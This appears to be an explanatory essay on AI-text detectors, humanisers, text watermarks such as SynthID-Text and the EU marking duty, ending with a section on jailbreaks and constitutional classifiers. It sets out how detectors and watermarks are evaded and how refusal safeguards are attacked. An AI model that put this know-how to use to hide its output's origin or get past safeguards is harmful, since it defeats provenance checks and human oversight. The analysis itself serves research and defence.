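Teachers and editors, like websites, want to tell people from machines. Many now use detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Unlike a CAPTCHA, which gives the visitor a task, a detector only examines finished text, so the program must judge by differences between human and machine writing.

We can still measure that gap in the same way. If a text passes whenever the detector does not flag it, the human pass rate minus the machine pass rate comes to

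gap = share of AI texts flagged − share of human texts flagged

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags as AI-written. This rate matters far more for detectors than for CAPTCHAs, because a person who fails a CAPTCHA can take another one, while a student whose own essay is flagged may face a misconduct hearing. Progress in AI also affects detectors differently from CAPTCHAs, because it can improve the detectors as well as the models that generate text.

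### From probabilities to a verdict

Some detectors calculate a statistical score. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so we can run a finished text through a model and see how likely it found each word. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability of each word given the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Models tend to choose words that models find likely, so low perplexity is evidence of AI. But a routine business letter is predictable whoever wrote it. Binoculars, a free detector, corrects for this by dividing the perplexity by a second figure, which measures how surprising one model finds another model's predictions on the same text. DetectGPT makes many slightly altered copies of a passage and checks whether they are less probable than the original,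 as they usually are if a model chose the original wording. These methods need no training examples. They work best, however, when the detector can consult the very model that wrote the text, as Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues noted in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023).

Other detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text. The commercial products Pangram and GPTZero work this way. A classifier can detect patterns of vocabulary and structure that perplexity doesn't measure, but its makers may have to retrain it when new models appear.

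### The argument that detection must fail

Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that detection gets harder as language models improve, whatever method the detector uses. Their argument rests on total variation distance (TV), which measures how much two sources of text differ. TV is the largest gap any detector could achieve between the share of AI texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. It is 0 if people and the model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

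They measured a detector's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

At any setting, a detector can flag at most a share of AI texts equal to its false-positive rate plus TV, and never more than all of them. Averaging this ceiling over every false-positive rate from 0 to 1 gives the bound:

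AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, the upper bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so the best possible detector would correctly rank a human text and an AI text at most 68% of the time. If it could flag no more than 1% of human texts, it would catch at most 21% of AI texts.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts a detector can catch at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
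| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The bound holds for any two sources of text, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on the assumption that TV shrinks as models improve. This is much harder to establish because there are far too many possible texts to estimate their probabilities directly. Sadasivan and colleagues tested the assumption on artificial data and on four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. For GPT-2, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell as the models grew. But the sorting discards most of what distinguishes one text from another, so the true TV was probably much higher and may not have fallen with the estimate.

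Companies also don't train their assistants simply to imitate human writing. A base model, which has only learned to continue text from the web and elsewhere, comes closer to imitating it. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had two versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B continue sentences by human writers. The detector Pangram gave the base model's text an average 98.8% probability of being human, and the chat-tuned version's text 17.1%. Much of what detectors recognise therefore seems to come from the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so a more capable assistant won't necessarily write more like a person.

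### The reply: collect more text

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but pointed out that TV grows with the amount of text. If a detector sees several samples from the same source, their combined TV approaches 1, however small the TV of each sample, unless the two sources are identical. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to

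(1 / TV²) × log(1 / (1 − A))

where TV is the distance for a single sample and A is the AUROC the detector should reach. As with repeated CAPTCHAs, halving the gap quadruples the amount required.

Suppose a detector flags 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones. On a single sentence it is nearly useless. If it scores 101 independent sentences from one writer and takes the majority result, it will be right about 98% of the time. If it flags 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones, it will need about 400 sentences to be as accurate.

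This reply applies only when all the samples come from the same source, so it does not cover an essay in which a student wrote some paragraphs and a chatbot wrote others. The basic proof also treats samples as independent, but sentences in an essay share a topic and a style. Chakraborty and colleagues extended the proof to dependent samples, for which detection requires more text. Finally, the proof concerns the best possible detector, which would use the exact probabilities of people and the model producing each text, but no real detector has those probabilities.

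Their experiments support the general trend. As passages got longer, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Paraphrasing the AI text lowered performance by roughly 15%, but longer passages still improved detection. In another test, a simple classifier scored 0.73 on single texts and 0.97 on pairs. That gain is suspiciously large, because a second independent text would raise 0.73 only to about 0.81 if scores followed normal distributions. The way the researchers built the pairs probably contributed.

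The amount of text available to a detector depends on whose writing is being judged. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) contrasts a social media account, which may have thousands of posts, with a class essay, for which a teacher often cannot get more samples.

### Unaltered AI text, 2023 to 2026

Early experience supported those who doubted that AI-written text could be detected reliably. OpenAI released a classifier in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. OpenAI reported that the classifier caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones.

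Later detectors did much better on text that nobody had tried to disguise. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a 2025 study of 1,992 passages including news, reviews and résumés, found that Pangram's false-positive and false-negative rates were both close to zero on medium and long passages. The largest recent comparison, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), used 36,427 documents from 24 collections, including student essays, peer reviews, news and fiction. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the texts that AI had written entirely and flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people, so its true false-positive rate on such texts is probably below 0.03%.

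One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but other tests also found few false positives. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when hardly any web text came from capable language models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, but that sample is too small to rule out a 1% false-positive rate. A detector with that rate would make no errors on 200 texts 13% of the time.

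No detector's gap can exceed TV, so if a detector catches 97% of AI texts and flags almost no human ones, TV is at least about 0.97 for those collections. The bound is correct, but it hardly limits how well detectors can do on unaltered text from current assistants.

Desai and colleagues also tested general-purpose models as detectors, giving each a document and written instructions but no examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the AI texts and flagged one of the 9,687 human ones, matching Pangram. On a smaller sample that included AI-edited text, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-4o from 2024 identified who had written the prose 55% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached 75% in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in November 2026. General progress in AI helped attackers against CAPTCHAs, but here it has also given defenders a good detector that needs no special training. OpenAI's GPT-6.1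 Sol was about as accurate and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram at its standard price.

The older statistical methods have not kept up with newer models. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had AI models rewrite 92 passages from US government agencies. Binoculars and a related method, Fast-DetectGPT, had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.57, little better than guessing. On the rewrites by 2026 models they scored 0.37 and 0.39, so they usually rated the human original as more likely to be AI. Part of the reason is that the models were rewriting human text, and doing so in a deliberately stiff style. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the two methods caught 91% to 94% of text that a model had written from scratch, but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten.

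### What a 1% false-positive rate means

If a university runs 10,000 essays by honest students through a detector with a 1% false-positive rate, the detector will flag about 100 of them. How much the university should trust a flag also depends on how many AI essays there are and what share of them the detector catches. The table adds 500 AI essays to the 10,000 human ones and assumes that the detector catches 97% of the AI essays if they are unaltered, or 4% if the students have disguised them.

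| False-positive rate | Honest students flagged | Share of flags that are wrong, unaltered AI essays | Share of flags that are wrong, disguised AI essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 17% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.2% | 5% |

An honest student's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with each essay submitted. If errors are independent, a student who submits 40 honest essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag when the false positive rate is 1%, and a 0.4% chance when it is 0.01%. The formula is the same as for CAPTCHA retries, but here repetition raises the risk to honest students. This is consistent with Chakraborty and colleagues, because a verdict that weighs all 40 essays together is more reliable, even though one that relies on any single flag is less so.

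A university could choose to act only when two detectors agree. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* compared Binoculars with an open version of Pangram on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. If that held for essays, two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of honest essays would both flag only about one in 10,000. The university would also catch fewer AI essays. Of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classed 108 as human. Nobody knows whether AI wrote those articles, but GPTZero also missed more AI text than Pangram in tests where the answer was known.

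Institutions do not always use the best detectors, or use them on the kind of text they suit. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one free and widely downloaded detector flagged 81% of human-written Kazakh passages. *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a 2025 case in which a detector marked a Renmin University professor's three years of fieldwork as probably AI-generated. Commercial detectors have also given a Chinese literary text from the year 675 a score above 50%. In *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, Johnston (2026) reports on writers who say that editors' detectors wrongly flagged their work and who don't know why. The professor could produce field notes as evidence, but a novelist may have little to show except earlier drafts.

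### People who let AI edit their work

Many disputed cases involve people who wrote a text themselves and then used AI to improve it. A detector cannot determine whether flagging such a text is a false positive, because that depends on whether the rules allow AI editing.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on the abstracts of 642 research papers in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The researchers then asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of each abstract, make it sound more human, and change at least something. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved older abstracts and 80% of the improved recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues call these light edits and conclude that detectors penalize acceptable help. But because the model was told to do more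 than correct errors, and nobody checked how much it changed, the results may not apply to a student who uses AI only to correct grammar.

Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 15% of the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero 9%. The rates varied widely by subject. Pangram flagged 2% of the chemistry abstracts but 27% of those in theology. They think this suggests that detectors treat subjects unevenly, and they show that abstracts with long and academic words tend to get higher scores. But the same detectors flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts. Unless theologians' style has changed a great deal in ten years, AI use probably explains most of the difference.

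People who run their own writing through paraphrasing software also risk having some detectors flag it as AI-written. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors, each set to flag 1% of human documents. After software paraphrased the documents, Binoculars flagged 14% and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%, while three other detectors still flagged 1% or less.

A cautious institution can choose to act only on "AI" verdicts and ignore "mixed" ones. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false-positive rate was very low, but it rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted mixed and less confident verdicts.

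### Disguised text

Writers can hide AI use in several ways, some of which take very little effort. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 297 passages in which models imitated a particular style. The detectors missed 10% to 18% of them. One of them, Pangram, missed 48% of the scientific passages by Gemini, though there were only 33.

Paraphrasing weakens older detectors more. In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues ran AI text through a paraphrasing model several times. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an OpenAI classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 60%. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.252, meaning it usually rated AI text as more human than human text. Paid readers gave 89% of the paraphrased passages high marks for grammar or quality.

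Companies now sell "humanisers", programs that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. After Karr and colleagues ran their AI abstracts through one of these, Undetectable AI, Pangram and GPTZero each flagged at most 4% of them. Students who used AI to polish their own work would therefore have been far more likely to get into trouble than students who had AI write everything and then used a humaniser.

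Other tests of humanisers gave much more varied results. Wang and colleagues examined 11 commercial humanisers, using October 2026 data from a public ranking that runs each tool's output through seven commercial detectors. On average, the detectors gave the best tool's output a 96% probability of being human and the worst tool's output 13%. The worst was Undetectable AI, which had defeated both detectors in the other study. The two studies used different texts and detectors, and probably different settings, so we can't tell whether detectors had become better at detecting its output. But a single test of one humaniser is a poor guide to how well humanisers work in general.

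Humanisers also introduce errors. Each of the 11 humanisers changed or dropped a number, a name or a phrase in quotation marks in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained one. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, many of which weren't quoting anyone. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. Each figure comes from about 20 documents, but someone who humanises a news article or a research summary would be unwise to publish it without checking every fact, which takes up some of the time the AI saved.

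Developers can also train a model against a detector, rewarding it when its text passes. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) found that such a model learned to pass mainly by simplifying its language. The model had learned how to evade the detector, which is different from learning to write like a person.

### Expert readers

People can detect AI text too, if they have read enough of it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed freelance readers 60 articles, half by people and half by GPT-4o. Four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is hardly better than chance, though they felt fairly confident. Five readers who often used AI for writing caught 93% of the AI articles on average and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones.

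These five experts then judged 240 more articles, some by newer models and some paraphrased or humanised. By majority vote, they misclassified only one of all 300 articles. Also by majority vote, they caught all 30 humanised articles by o1-pro, the newest model in the study. Pangram caught 27, GPTZero 14 and Binoculars two. A version of Pangram trained on humanised text caught 29, but it wrongly flagged three of the 30 human articles in that batch.

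The experts looked for words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", as well as formulaic structure and vague, optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers tended to suspect any unusual word or neutral tone. One of the five experts had done well on the earlier models but caught none of the humanised articles, having relied heavily on informality as a sign of a human writer. The vote still succeeded because the other four looked for different signs.

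The group of readers is small, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because they resembled the first reader who did well. With no false positives on 150 human-written articles, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2%, which would mean 200 false accusations in 10,000 essays. Each reader earned $2 an article, so a vote of five would cost $10 an essay, or $100,000 for 10,000 essays. A university could more sensibly save such readers for essays a detector has already flagged. The readers can also give reasons that the student can answer, although the general models that Desai and colleagues tested do that too.

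### Whether the gap is shrinking

| Year | Detector | Unaltered AI text caught | Humanised AI text caught | Human texts flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI's classifier | 26% | – | 9% | OpenAI |
| 2025 | GPTZero | 91% | 47% | 0.7% of 150 | Russell and colleagues |
| 2025 | Pangram | 100% | 90% | 2% of 150 | Russell and colleagues |
| 2026 | GPTZero | 85% | 4% | 0% of 306 | Karr and colleagues |
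| 2026 | Pangram 3.2 | 97% | 2–3% | 0% of 306 | Karr and colleagues |
| 2026 | Pangram 4.1 | 97% | – | 0% of 9,687 | Desai and colleagues |

The gap has widened since 2023 for people who do not disguise their AI text, even though the models have improved enormously. There seem to be many such people. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Pangram labelled 770 of 1,559 recent public peer reviews as AI. If its false-positive rate on peer reviews is close to its rate on older text, almost all of those reviewers used AI and did not hide it successfully. CAPTCHAs are different because nearly everyone who sends a program to a sign-up page wants it to get through, while many people who use a chatbot to write a review never think about detectors.

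For people who do adapt, the gap can range from almost nothing to about 90 points, depending on the tool and the detector. They can often run a text through a public detector before submitting it, which gives them much the same advantage as the CAPTCHA solver that trained itself on image grids. The detector's makers can respond by training on humanised text. According to figures that the LessWrong post *one pager brief on pangram labs* takes from a research paper, this training raised Pangram's detection of humanised text from 73% to 94%, while GPTZero caught 35%.

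Detectors also have an advantage that CAPTCHAs never had, because the same text can be tested again as detectors improve. A program that gets past a CAPTCHA has its account and need not pass that test again, but a humanised thesis stays in the library, where anyone can run it through a better detector five years later.

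## Watermarks, a gap made on purpose

Detectors of AI-written text rely on differences that happen to exist between human and machine writing. A company that runs a language model can also create a difference on purpose, by making the model leave a statistical pattern in its text. This pattern is called a watermark, and the company can later check for it with a secret key. This difference doesn't depend on the model writing worse than people, or even differently in any way a reader could notice.

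### Counting the favoured words

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a pattern in these draws:

1. The software combines a key with the previous token to start a random number generator.
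2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. Each previous token gives a different split.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, and the model draws as usual.
4. To check a text, anyone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. This doesn't require the model.

The bonus matters only where more than one word is likely to come next. If a green word and a red word each had a 50% chance, the bonus of 2 used in the researchers' main test changes those chances to 88% and 12%. But a word as predictable as "Obama" after "Barack" will probably appear even if it is red, since a red word that was 99% likely stays at least 93% likely.

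People who write without the key choose green tokens only as often as chance predicts. The checker measures how far a text exceeds this:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and g is the green share of the vocabulary. If 130 of 200 tokens are green and the two lists are equally long, chance predicts 100, so z = 30/√50, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged texts with z above 4, which chance alone produces about three times in 100,000.

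They tested this on roughly 500 passages of 200 tokens from a small model. On average, 159.5 of the 200 tokens were green, and the checker caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of the misses were passages where the model had few likely options for the next word, typically because it was reproducing memorised text.

The false-positive rate of a watermark can be calculated. The makers of an ordinary detector have to estimate theirs from samples of human writing, and the estimate may be wrong for another subject or language. Because a watermark splits the vocabulary at random, its rate is the same for all writers unless they repeat word pairs. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a biography that repeats the name will collect too many green tokens, so a careful checker counts each pair only once. At a false-positive rate of three in 100,000, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays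 would have about a one in four chance of wrongly flagging at least one.

The table gives z for texts of different lengths, with half the vocabulary green.

| Green tokens | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.2 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 65% | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 57.5% | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 |

Mixing a text that is 65% green with an equal amount of human writing, which is about 50% green, lowers the green share to 57.5%. This halves the gap from human writing, so detecting the watermark with the same confidence takes four times as much text. Similarly, halving the gap between human and machine pass rates on a CAPTCHA roughly quadruples the number of CAPTCHAs needed to tell them apart.

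### SynthID-Text

A bonus for green words changes what the model writes, and might make it slightly worse. Google DeepMind designed SynthID-Text to avoid this. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it chooses each token by a knockout tournament. In a small version with three rounds, the model draws eight candidates from its own probabilities, and the same word may appear several times. The key and the previous four tokens determine each word's score, 0 or 1, for each round. Candidates meet in pairs, the higher score wins, and the software breaks ties at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

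Likely words enter the tournament more often, so they win more often. The scores are in effect coin tosses, so over many contexts no word becomes more or less likely to be chosen. The checker looks up the scores of the words in a text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about one half, and marked text averages higher. The researchers mostly used 30 rounds, which added 0.57% to the time one model took per token.

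In a live trial, Google sent a random share of the questions put to its Gemini chatbot to a watermarked version and an equal number to the ordinary one. Over nearly 20 million responses, the watermarked version's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, both well within what chance would produce. People who compared a smaller model's answers to 3,000 questions side by side also had no significant preference. These results are good evidence that the watermark doesn't bother readers. The published detection tests used smaller, freely available models, so they don't show how often the checker works on Gemini's text.

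### What companies have deployed

Google later watermarked Gemini's responses. Anthropic followed in August 2026 with its own version of SynthID-Text, according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). By early December, the table in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed models as old as Claude Opus 3, though the mark on several older models may be unreliable if a customer changes the randomness settings.

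OpenAI announced its textGrain watermarking scheme on 5 October. *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026) reported that OpenAI would start with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. Business customers who use its API can opt in. OpenAI says the scheme "matched or exceeded" rivals such as SynthID, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

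Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's checker catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Pangram, a detector that uses no watermark key, caught 97% of unaltered AI texts with hardly any false positives. The two tests used different texts, but OpenAI's watermark does not seem to beat a good ordinary detector on unedited text.

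Progress in AI may be part of the reason. Dathathri and colleagues point out that larger models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, and that training on human feedback can increase this concentration. This leaves fewer free word choices in which to hide a pattern than there were with the small model that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in 2023.

Editing does a lot of damage to a watermark because each token's score also depends on the tokens before it. In the green-list scheme, a token keeps its mark only if it and the previous token both survive. Changing a quarter of the tokens at random therefore leaves 56% of the pattern (0.75²). In SynthID-Text, each score depends on the previous four tokens, so the same edits leave only 24% (0.75⁵). If OpenAI's scores follow normal distributions, and the edited passages were also 200 tokens long, the drop in detection from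 80% to 17% means the edits destroyed a little over half the signal. The checker would then need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% again.

### The argument that any watermark can be removed

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved under two assumptions that no watermark can stop a determined attacker. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the text much worse. A weak watermark resists only certain kinds of edit, such as changes to a limited number of words.

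Their starting point is that a cheating student doesn't need to preserve the essay the model wrote. Any other essay that would get the same grade will do. They assume that the attacker can

1. judge whether a text is at least as good an answer as the original, and
2. make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that can lead from any good answer to any other in a manageable number of steps.

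The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the text is still good enough, and repeats. After enough steps, the text is effectively a random choice among all the good answers. It no longer depends on the original text, so it no longer depends on the key. The checker will flag it no more often than its false-positive rate. A checker that almost never flags honest writers must therefore miss almost everything this attack produces, however the mark works and however well the company guards the key.

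Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that judging a text is no harder than writing one, so the watermarked model could serve as the judge. They expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. In a thought experiment, an attacker asks a very capable model for an answer that also meets an arbitrary condition, chosen so that only one good answer qualifies. The model then cannot embed a watermark by choosing among good answers, though models in 2023 could not follow such instructions.

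They also tried the attack on three watermarks, using much weaker models to make the changes. The average z-score for the green-list scheme fell from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4, as an independent judge, preferred the originals only slightly, with an average score of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

*CLUE-MARK* (2024) proves a related result for images. No watermark can simultaneously mark its own images reliably, reject others, be undetectable without the key, and survive every change that preserves quality. If marks are undetectable, replacing a picture with one marked using a different key does not change the quality. A perfectly robust checker would therefore have to accept the second picture, although it should reject it.

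### Replies to the argument

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions. They attacked three watermarks with seven editing methods, ranging from replacing single words to paraphrasing whole documents, and allowed up to 1,000 steps.

Contrary to the second assumption, the researchers found that the edited texts never became independent of the originals. Given an edited text and two possible originals, language models eventually identified the right one in all 4,555 tests. The researchers also doubt that small changes can connect all good answers, since turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* one phrase at a time would probably produce some very bad stories along the way.

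This shows that the attack does not work the way the proof describes, but a text can lose its watermark long before it loses all trace of its origin. Sentence-by-sentence paraphrasing removed one of the three watermarks 75% of the time, even though the models could still match every text with its original.

The evidence against the first assumption is stronger. The best automatic judge scored only 77% on a measure of agreement with people on whether an edit had preserved quality. On average, the attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time. When people reviewed a sample of the successes, they thought the original was better in about 60% of cases, which reduced the average success rate to 10%.

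The average includes several methods that hardly worked, but an attacker would use the best one. After allowing for the human reviews, the best method succeeded 49% of the time against the weakest watermark and 18% and 23% against the other two. These figures are rough because people reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and Harel-Canada and colleagues concede that better ones could make the attack practical.

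The theorem matters mainly to attackers who have no unmarked model as good as the marked one, because anyone who has one can use it to generate a new answer. Humanisers work by rewriting text, and Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its mark.

### What a secret key protects

A watermark is hard to find without its key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to determine without the key whether Claude Fable 5.1 was watermarked, as Anthropic said it was. A SynthID-style watermark makes a model slightly more likely to choose certain words after a given run of tokens, so the test had the model repeatedly write a run of digits and then choose one of four words. A published version of the test found no sign of a watermark in ten set-ups.

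One possible explanation is that SynthID-Text leaves the mark out when a run of tokens repeats. If Anthropic's version also counts runs in the user's question, a model that copies digits from the question would leave no mark exactly where the test looks for one. Desyatirikov confirmed this effect on an open model but could not check how Claude works.

In a redesigned test, Fable's preference among four fruits varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit of a 40-digit number. Two Claude models thought to have no watermark varied by 7 and 12 points. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An open model without a watermark also varied by 59 points. When Anthropic later added watermarks to the two other Claude models, one developed the same pattern as Fable, with no refusals.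 This makes a watermark the most likely explanation, but reaching that conclusion took thousands of queries with a method whose design is public.

Keeping the key and the checker private also deprives attackers of the feedback that a CAPTCHA gives them, so someone editing a watermarked essay can't tell when to stop. In experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, attackers without the checker succeeded 26% of the time, but would have succeeded 36% of the time had they been able to stop at the lowest watermark score. Anthropic gives access to its checker only to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media, researchers and educational organisations, and to some businesses. Access to OpenAI's checker will also start with researchers, according to *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. These restrictions mean that most people who want to check a text cannot.

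A key also makes forgery harder, since nobody without it knows which words to choose, but Dathathri and colleagues warn that attackers may learn to imitate a mark. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) examines a design with two keys, where the company marks content with a secret key and anyone can check it with a public one. Anonymous web tokens rely on the same kind of cryptography. A digital signature normally fails if anything changes, so the two-key design also needs a method of summarising content that gives the same result after harmless edits and that attackers cannot fool.

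Anthropic's checker estimates only whether Claude was involved in a text, and no watermark key can establish who wrote it. If an author has Claude translate an essay, the translation carries the mark because Claude chooses every word, but if Claude corrects only the grammar, there may be too few new words for the mark to be detected. Someone who wants to discredit an author could have Claude rewrite the author's work and circulate the result.

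Watermarks also can't identify text from models that don't add them. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the step that adds the mark. Each company also has its own key, so a thorough check needs every company's checker. If ten checkers each had a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, a teacher who used all ten would wrongly flag nearly 10% of essays that students wrote themselves.

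### The EU's marking duty

Companies are adding watermarks now largely because of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, in a form that machines can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave systems on the market before that date until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, so the duty now applies to them too. Breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

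A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. According to a summary by Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, no single method is reliable enough, and providers should usually combine at least two. For a picture or a PDF, these can be a watermark and a signed note in the file's metadata. Plain text has no metadata, so it can't carry the note. The code exempts text of under 200 tokens from watermarking, which is sensible because a short text contains little evidence.

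By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code for providers, according to the European Commission, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission's list does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, two Chinese companies that publish open models. The law still applies to companies that serve the EU without signing, but they have not committed to this method.

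People who use AI have a much narrower duty. They generally have to disclose AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public about certain matters of public interest, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Even then, they don't have to disclose it if someone legally responsible for the publication has properly reviewed the text.

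## Refusals by language models under attack

A company that runs a language model wants to answer nearly everyone but refuse a small number of dangerous requests, such as those for help with making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. People who want such help look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its makers trained it to refuse. Refusals serve a different purpose from CAPTCHAs, detectors and watermarks, which help to establish whether a person or a machine is behind something. But as a defence, refusals have a lot in common with CAPTCHAs, and for years they were about as easy to get past. Since 2025, the best-defended models have become much harder to jailbreak.

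### Training and classifiers

A language model first learns to continue almost any kind of text, including dangerous instructions if it has the necessary knowledge. Companies then train it further on requests and suitable replies, rewarding it for helping with ordinary requests and declining harmful ones. This training makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests but doesn't remove the knowledge, so the model may still answer a harmful request in a form that the training did not cover.

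Many companies therefore add classifiers, separate programs that estimate whether a request or a reply is harmful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built a pair of them:

1. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted subjects in ordinary language. It allowed explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
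2. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and replies on both kinds of subject.
3. Software translated and reworded these examples and added known kinds of jailbreak. Another model invented further attacks.
4. The researchers trained one classifier on the requests and one on the replies, along with a large stock of harmless examples so that neither would block too much.

The reply classifier updates its score after every token, and the system cuts the reply off as soon as the score passes a set limit.

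Layers like these help most if they fail on different inputs. If refusal training and a classifier each missed 10% of attacks, and their errors were independent, only 1% of attacks would get past both. But attackers search for inputs that both layers miss, so the actual share may be higher.

A milder alternative to refusing a request is to send it to a weaker model. When the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 flag a request about cybersecurity, it goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that, as a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. If the classifiers flag a harmless request by mistake, the customer still gets an answer, though not the best one available.

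### What robustness means

A defence is robust if it keeps working when somebody is trying to defeat it. As with detectors, a robustness figure means little without the false positive rate, which here is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses.

Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. They reason that an untrained person trying to make a weapon would need many correct answers and could not tell when one was wrong. If a jailbreak got each of ten answers 80% of the time, independently, it would get all ten only 11% of the time. This reasoning is weaker for cyberattacks, because one working program may be enough and the attacker can run it to see whether it works.

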